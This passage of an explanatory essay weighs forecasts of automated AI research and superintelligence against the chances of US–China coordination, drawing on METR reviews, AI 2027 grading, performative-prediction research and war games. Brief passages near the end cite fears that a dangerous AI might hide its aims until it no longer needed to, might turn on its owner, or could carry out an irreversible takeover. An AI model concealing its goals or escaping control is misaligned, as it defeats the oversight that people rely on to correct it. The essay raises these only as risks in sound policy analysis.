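The February date becomes later if the runs also have to match a 1.2-fold effect in May, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of them rely on data from one company. The forecasters also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 not far below 50%.

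The November condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is closer to business as usual than the August one because it allows companies to spend compute on customers and pursue products. It leaves unclear whether a delay like Anthropic's six weeks would be substantial.

### When companies measure themselves

Much of the evidence about automated research comes from the companies automating it. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Forecasts based on these figures also depend on the curve used to extend them. Assuming the February figure was 1%, the share would reach 90% around the end of November 2027 if it kept growing in a straight line, or in about February 2027 if it followed an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels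 off.

Surveys are even harder to interpret. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Yet METR estimated that the company's overall progress had only doubled. Both figures can be roughly right if compute is the main constraint on research, but people may also misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them.

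Counting code is a way to estimate productivity without asking people for their opinions. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that this implies researchers' output had more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa (2026) notes that some of his colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

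Companies can underestimate their progress too. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but suggests those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has promised a report with the company's own analysis of its speed, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Forecasters will then be able to compare the two accounts, but not to check the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

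### Task lengths beyond the test

METR's time horizon was the best independent measure of progress in coding until models exceeded its range. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it could complete tasks of that length half the time. METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is seven more doublings. At four months per doubling, a forecaster who thinks an automated coder needs a one-year horizon has to extend the trend for more than two years past the last reliable measurement. Kokotajlo requires an 80% success rate, so he has to extend it even further.

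The answer also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times longer than on METR's test, while the horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on that test. The same model could therefore have a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on typical company work.

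In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that this difference undermines the forecasts. He uses OpenAI and Google data on the work their own staff give to AI, and finds much shorter horizons than forecasters assume. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam concludes that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing, whereas Redwood Research didn't think it was growing rapidly.

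Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures. He may be right about OpenAI and Google while METR is right about Anthropic. AI could also speed up research a lot while handling only short tasks, since METR heard that most of the benefit at Anthropic came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. In that case, Naam's data would be a reason to doubt that AI will soon work without people, but not to doubt that it has already made them faster.

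### Whether the feedback loop will keep accelerating

METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later decided that people were reading too much into them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suggests that extra compute for experiments probably contributed to the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also need compute to try out ideas. The cause matters for a forecast because an acceleration caused by better AI can reinforce itself, while one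 caused by extra experiments continues only as long as the company can keep adding chips at a sufficient rate.

He also separates automating AI research from building superintelligence. The *AI Futures Model* treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that is better than experts at nearly everything as more of the same research. Sceptics think that step requires data from other fields, such as medicine or law, which even a brilliant AI researcher might be slow to collect. METR studied only AI research, so someone could accept all its findings and still expect superintelligence to take many years.

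In September, according to Exame, more than 20 researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would be an important step towards a superhuman AI researcher, but mid-2028 is later than the AI Futures Project now expects the superhuman researcher itself.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* contains enough specific predictions for people to grade it, and several have.

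| When | Who graded it | What they graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of September 2025 | An outside reader | Predictions for mid-2025 | About one month behind |
| February 2026 | Lifland and Kokotajlo | Numerical predictions for 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| July 2026 | Lifland and Kokotajlo | The same kind of prediction, with more data | About 75% |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | Newer predictions, with some older ones removed | About 70–90% |
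| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Only how much AI speeds up AI progress | Five months ahead |

*Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reader, warned that the mid-2025 predictions were the easiest to verify. The later percentages depend on how the graders combine different kinds of prediction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reached 65% by averaging across categories. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. In August the group removed the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and compute predictions for late 2025, so part of the later improvement may come from grading a different set of predictions.

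The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speedup of research, the prediction that matters most for takeoff, was at only 17% of the predicted level, while revenue was at 80%. A reply on behalf of the graders pointed out that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, which made later progress look slower.

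AI's effect on research had been one of the scenario's weakest predictions, but by November it was the basis for the claim that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. The change reflects both real progress and a new source of evidence. If METR's estimate is too high, much of the five-month lead would disappear.

The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate than its technical ones. Its largest numerical error in August was on public attention to AI, at least on the survey the group used. The scenario has China merging its AI projects and putting most of its effort into acquiring compute by mid-2026, but China had done neither. Anthropic and OpenAI had not secured their systems as well as OpenBrain does in the scenario. But the prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the seven-month gap that one analysis found. This suggests the group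 may be better at forecasting what AI can do than how people will respond to it.

The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the model published in December 2025 pushed the forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. The group moved its dates about a year and a half earlier in April and slightly earlier again in August. Lifland then moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months.

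### Why published dates disagree

Other forecasters give much later dates, but often for different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, has separate questions on what it calls weakly general AI and the first general AI system.

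| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Median or likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Unclear at the time | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Unclear at the time | Mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
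| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | The same | It arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

Differences in milestones alone can explain a large gap between forecasts. An automated coder only has to replace the programmers at one company, while the institute's AI has to outperform good lawyers, accountants and managers as well. On Metaculus, the forecasts for two definitions of general AI are four years apart, even though similar numbers of people answered each question.

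The institute's dates assume that such an AI arrives this century. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40%, though panel medians don't combine exactly. By the experts' estimates, arrival would therefore become more likely than not only after 2050.

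Metaculus asks when something will actually happen, so its forecasters should allow for laws, treaties, crashes and wars. The AI Futures Project deliberately excludes most of these. Two people who agreed completely about the technology could give dates years apart if one expected governments to intervene and the other assumed they wouldn't.

The forecasts were also made in different months. The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before METR studied Anthropic, and has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its next survey should show how much of the disagreement was about evidence. But to separate technical disagreement from expectations about politics, the institute would have to ask experts for a date assuming that nobody slows down.

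## Forecasting whether coordination happens and what it changes

A forecaster who wants to predict what will happen, not just what would happen if nobody slowed down, has to estimate how likely companies and governments are to coordinate. Trends are much less useful for this than for forecasting AI progress, which comes from thousands of people working on millions of chips, so few individual decisions change its pace much. A US–China agreement, by contrast, could depend on two leaders and a few advisers. In *AI 2027*, the ending changes if two members of a ten-person committee switch their votes. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, say they came to respect the role of chance after running 43 role-playing games about an AI race. They cite Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose personal decisions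 probably prevented a nuclear war.

Forecasters also have few similar cases to learn from, and the decision-makers may read the forecast before deciding. CFG considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios but chose to focus on the decisions that could lead to each one.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

Unlike a weather forecast, a traffic forecast can change what it predicts. If an app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. A prediction can also make its outcome more likely. If a video site predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, that person is more likely to watch it. Researchers call both cases performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation where making a prediction can change reality.

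In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because people would change their behaviour in response to any forecast they took seriously. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s that a forecaster who knows how people will react can sometimes publish a forecast that comes true anyway.

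An example with invented numbers shows how that might work for AI. The chance of a catastrophe is 60% if forecasters say there is no danger, and every two points they add to their published forecast frighten governments into reducing the risk by one point. Publishing 60% therefore brings the risk down to 30%, which makes the forecaster look alarmist. The accurate forecast is 40%, because publishing it brings the risk down to 40%.

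A published forecast that remains correct after people react to it always exists if their reactions change smoothly with the forecast. On a square graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge has to touch the diagonal, where the two are equal. But governments may react abruptly. If a published risk of 30% or more led them to sign a treaty that cut the real risk from 50% to 10%, no public forecast could be right. A forecast of 30% or more would be too high because the real risk would fall to 10%, and a lower forecast would be too low because the risk would stay at 50%.

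A forecast of the treaty itself can have several right answers, because publishing it can change the treaty's chances. Perhaps officials don't prepare for talks if forecasters put the chance of success at 20% or less, and the real chance is 5%. If forecasters say 60% or more, officials prepare seriously and the real chance is 70%. Between those forecasts, the real chance rises steadily. A forecaster would be right to publish either 5% or 70%. (44% would also be right, but a slightly higher or lower forecast would move the real chance even further in the same direction.) This resembles the stag hunt, in which each side cooperates only if it expects the other to.

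A forecast can therefore be accurate and still do harm. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find predictions that meet strict tests of accuracy, even when those predictions influence events, but warns that such predictions aren't always desirable. In the treaty example, someone who published a forecast of 5% would see nothing afterwards to suggest that a different forecast might have led to a better result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this kind of stable prediction to an echo chamber.

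They also distinguish learning (predicting the world as it is) from steering (moving the world towards a prediction). The AI Futures Project openly tries to do both. It gives Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening and campaigns for it. If the campaign succeeds, the estimate may look too low, but the group would welcome that.

Most of this research concerns software that makes many predictions and can be retrained on people's reactions. With repeated retraining, the predictions become stable if the reactions are mild enough. In the catastrophe example, a forecaster might start at 60% and then keep publishing the risk that resulted from the previous forecast. The next forecasts would be 30%, 45% and 37.5%, getting closer to 40% each time. If governments removed more than one point of risk for every point on the forecast, the swings between forecasts would grow instead. AI takeoff may happen only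 once, so forecasters can't learn by repeated trial how governments will respond to their forecasts.

### Whether *AI 2027* affected events

Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. The scenario could have made the race it describes less likely by frightening officials, or more likely by convincing them that the United States was already in one. The size of its readership doesn't show whether it had either effect.

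Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, credits the scenario with predicting that coding agents would quickly take over in early 2026, as well as something like the dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable model. He helped write it, so he is not a neutral judge. The scenario is unlikely to have caused the rise of coding agents, because companies could make a lot of money from them whether or not anyone had read it. It could more plausibly have influenced a dispute between a company and the government, where a few officials' fears can matter a great deal. Proving this would require documents or testimony showing that those officials would otherwise have acted differently.

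The group's influence on other scenario writers is easier to trace. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were on the expert panel that advised CFG, which also used *AI 2027*'s estimates of available compute as an upper limit for its own. Two other panel members wrote the Canadian report on AI scenarios discussed below, which cites both CFG and *AI 2027*. The three sets of scenarios are therefore not independent warnings of an intelligence explosion.

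### How long past agreements lasted

Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly under Plan A is that the deal falls apart. He cites the START and New START treaties, which he says lasted "a good few decades", and the Iran nuclear deal, which "barely made it two years". The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has done much better.

| Agreement | What it limits or limited | How long it was in effect | What happened |
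|---|---|---|---|
| START and New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 1994 to 2026, with a gap of about 14 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | January 2016 to May 2018, with US participation | The United States withdrew |
| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Since 1989 | Still in force |

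START is the closest match for the inspections in Plan A. Under the treaty, two rivals that didn't trust each other counted and inspected large, expensive objects, much as the United States and China would inspect data centres. But a few hidden missiles would not have overturned the nuclear balance, whereas a modest secret lead in AI might let one side pull far ahead.

The Iran nuclear deal shows that inspections are not enough to keep an agreement in force. A new US president abandoned it while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. A US–China deal that began in 2029 and was meant to last until 2040 would have to survive the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036.

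The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because companies could replace the banned chemicals without giving up refrigerators or aerosols. Countries that joined also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't. AI companies have no obvious substitute for a more capable model. Plan A tries to provide one by letting companies and countries grow rich from AI below the ceiling. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on how rich they become.

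Kokotajlo thinks countries have better reasons to accept limits on AI than they had for nuclear weapons, because AI is more likely to turn on its owner and easier for a president to use to become a dictator at home. He compares Plan A to the US–Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials planned together constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. He expects hundreds of officials on each side to stay in continual contact, rather than just sign a treaty. But the wartime alliance had a common enemy and broke down soon after that enemy was defeated. A deal based on fear of AI could weaken similarly if several years passed without an accident.

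These cases are too few to give a failure rate, and they show only how long agreements last once governments reach them. The many negotiations that produced nothing are just as relevant to whether the United States and China will agree at all.

### What people do in simulated races

Games with human players can supply some of the missing cases. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran their game, *Intelligence Rising*, between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years, and a US election takes place every second turn. Teams choose their policies and research without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep their actions secret. The game leads up to AI that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a roll of the dice usually decides whether that AI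 is safe.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop this AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Companies lectured governments about safety and then neglected it themselves. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader before it could finish.

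In the games, governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Even governments that acted strongly and early sometimes shifted their attention elsewhere in later turns. A change from a Democratic to a Republican US president usually disrupted agreements. The best outcomes almost always involved coordination, and games in which players paused development before the final level also tended to go better.

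Some of these results were built into the game. Its designers let companies outpace governments that didn't plan ahead, so governments' slowness was partly an assumption. Players also wanted to win and faced no consequences after the last turn, which made cheating on that turn more tempting than it would be in a continuing relationship.

The evidence is also informal. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, which mostly uses words like "often" and "a few" instead of counts. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They left out games that used a newer set of policy options, which might have made government players more inventive.

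The players weren't typical either. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Even these players wouldn't wait, which is striking, but it isn't good evidence about real companies. Real companies did delay models in 2026, though never when they were so close to gaining so much. The finding that China behaved more consistently than the United States in the games is weaker still, because most players were European or American and many felt less comfortable in Chinese roles.

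The reactive governments in *Intelligence Rising* resemble those in the AI Futures Project's war games, where agreements to shut AI down usually came too late.

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a one-day exercise, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report what groups of participants said about several imagined worlds of 2030, ranging from stalled AI to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

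The exercise shows what worries people who might advise governments, but it can't show what governments would choose, because nobody made moves or faced a rival. One group imagined the only country with superintelligence pretending to make an agreement and destroy its system, then continuing in secret. The same group thought the mere belief that a country had superintelligence could provoke an attack. An inspection system would therefore have to catch countries that cheated and reassure countries that wrongly believed a rival had superintelligence.

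Some Ottawa participants called a superintelligence controlled only by China "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising*, however, became more willing over the years to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries, because they had seen attempts to prevent defeat end in war. People who agree with those Ottawa participants will want to keep racing at a much higher level of risk than people who agree with the facilitators.

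### Combining the paths

Once forecasters have estimated the chance of an agreement, they can combine it with their forecasts of the technology. They multiply the chance of each path by what they expect to happen on it, then add the results. All the numbers below are illustrative:

| Path | Chance of the path | Chance of superintelligence by 2030 on it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective agreement | 15% | 2% | 0.3 points |
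| Full speed | 85% | 50% | 42.5 points |
| Overall | 100% | | 42.8% |

The gap between 50% and 42.8% comes entirely from the chance of an agreement. Doubling that chance to 30% would lower the overall figure to 35.6%.

A table with only two paths leaves out most of what happened in 2026. Suppose partial measures, such as a US law or repeated pauses by companies, have a 25% chance of happening and would leave a 35% chance of superintelligence by 2030. The full-speed path then has a 60% chance, and the overall chance of superintelligence by 2030 becomes about 39%. In the original two-path calculation, if the agreement has a 40% chance of collapsing early enough to raise the chance of superintelligence by 2030 from 2% to 35%, the total rises from 42.8% to 44.8%.

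Governments are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing quickly, so futures without an agreement will more often be ones where progress was slow anyway. A forecaster who gave fast progress a 50% chance by imagining a typical future might have to lower that figure for futures without an agreement.

### Why coordinated futures can look dangerous

The same connection makes it easy to misjudge how much coordination helps. A forecaster can get the benefit badly wrong by subtracting the risk of catastrophe in futures with coordination from the risk in futures without it.

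In a hypothetical set of 2,000 possible futures, half are alarming, with obvious accidents and misbehaving AI, and half are calm. Coordination halves the risk in both, from 60% to 30% in alarming futures and from 20% to 10% in calm ones. But people coordinate in 40% of the alarming futures and only 5% of the calm ones.

| Kind of future | Number | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, with coordination | 400 | 120 | 30% |
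| Alarming, without | 600 | 360 | 60% |
| Calm, with coordination | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Calm, without | 950 | 190 | 20% |
| All with coordination | 450 | 125 | About 28% |
| All without | 1,550 | 550 | About 35% |

Coordination halves the risk, but comparing futures with and without it shows a reduction of only about a fifth. The comparison understates the effect because almost nine in ten coordinated futures are alarming, compared with about four in ten of the rest. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than other people even when their treatment works.

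The comparison can even make coordination look slightly harmful when it reduces risk. If people coordinated in 80% of the alarming futures instead of 40%, the risk would be about 29% in the coordinated futures and about 27% in the others, even though coordination would still halve the risk everywhere.

Someone deciding whether to coordinate needs to know the causal effect of coordination, or how much the risk would change if coordination were the only difference. The average risk would be 20% with coordination in all 2,000 futures and 40% with coordination in none. Statisticians call imposing a change like this an intervention. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) also treats the use of a predictive model as an intervention, because a prediction can affect the result as well as describe it.

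The error can also make coordination look too good. Governments that manage to agree may be more competent in other ways, and their companies may already be more careful. Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of the risk under different levels of political will can guide a decision only if they reflect the effect of the effort itself, and not other differences between the worlds where people make that effort and those where they don't. The good results of cooperative games in *Intelligence Rising* have the same weakness, since players who cooperated may have been more cautious in general.

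Forecasters would do better to estimate how much the risk would change if, on the day the two leaders meet, they signed the agreement instead of going home without one, with the same AI systems, companies and leaders in both cases. Nobody can observe both outcomes, but forecasters would at least be estimating the effect of the agreement itself.

### What would trigger an agreement

CFG lists public backlash among the forces that could make an agreement more likely, but sets a high threshold for it, with more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut AI progress down completely. It also thinks that large-scale misuse of AI could affect the chance of a treaty or an arms race. An attack that frightens both the US and China might bring them together, but if one blames the other, it may race harder.

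Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that policies politicians had thought impossible can suddenly become acceptable in a crisis. They cite the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. These examples show that governments can change course quickly, but in each case they made the biggest changes after the damage had begun. That would be too late if the crisis were an irreversible AI takeover.

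A useful warning therefore has to be serious enough to change leaders' minds and limited enough to leave them in control. The break-in at Hugging Face was limited enough, but it and the incidents that followed have so far led to short pauses, voluntary promises and a US–China dialogue. The most dangerous system might give no warning if it hid its aims until it no longer needed to, as Kokotajlo fears.

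It helps to break the forecast into steps. For example, there might be a 60% chance of a sufficiently alarming incident while people can still respond, a 50% chance that the US and Chinese governments then seek limits instead of racing harder, and a 50% chance that their talks succeed. Multiplying these gives 15%, the figure in the combined forecast above. These numbers are invented, but incident reports, political history and past negotiations provide evidence about different steps. Forecasters who multiply many steps can underestimate the chance of an agreement because they forget other ways it could happen. For instance, the two governments might reach one without a dramatic incident, by gradually extending their dialogue.

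Timing makes the first step harder. Alexander expects Plan A's monitoring equipment to take one or two years. If an incident in December 2026 persuaded both governments to start work on it at once, it would be ready between December 2027 and December 2028. In July, according to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. His group's November forecast for a superhuman AI researcher was 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The two governments might therefore have to stop first and rely on cruder checks while engineers finished the equipment.

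Preparation could shorten the delay. Alexander borrows an idea from the economist Milton Friedman, that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that, before anyone knows which of their scenarios will occur, work should begin even on measures that only one of them would require, such as an enforceable agreement to ban superintelligence. A forecaster should raise their estimate of the chance of coordination if governments start paying for monitoring equipment or drafting terms, even if their leaders still say they don't want a deal.

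### How to forecast a deal that may collapse

CFG's scenarios show why knowing that an agreement was signed isn't enough to forecast what follows. In its Diplomacy scenario, a major incident interrupts AI progress, and the same initial slowdown can lead to two endings. In Licensed Utopia, development continues slowly under control. In Unstable Pause, competition returns and companies resume building larger models.

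A simple way to include this is to give the deal a chance of collapsing each year:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance it lasts 5 years | Chance it lasts 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 72% |
| 6% | 73% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 9% |

START and New START had one breakdown in about 30 years, which would suggest a yearly rate of around 3%. The defender of Plan A gave the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by 2040, which implies about 6% a year from 2029. In a real deal, the risk would vary from year to year, rising after an election or when a new method made cheating easier.

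Forecasters also need to estimate how high the risk of catastrophe would be if a deal collapsed. Suppose the risk is 40% without a deal and 10% if the deal holds. If the deal has a 50% chance of collapsing, it still reduces the overall risk as long as the risk after a collapse is below 70%. If it has an 80% chance of collapsing, the risk after a collapse has to be below 47.5%, so the deal would increase the overall risk if its collapse led to even a moderately more dangerous race.

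Tom Davidson warns about "dry tinder", the compute that builds up during a deal. This compute could make the risk after a collapse higher than if there had never been a deal, but the safety research done in the meantime could make it lower. Which effect is larger depends partly on when the deal ends, because compute and knowledge about alignment would grow only a little in one year but far more in ten. A forecasting question only about whether the United States and China will sign an agreement by 2030 would resolve the same way for a deal that lasts eleven months as for one that lasts eleven years.
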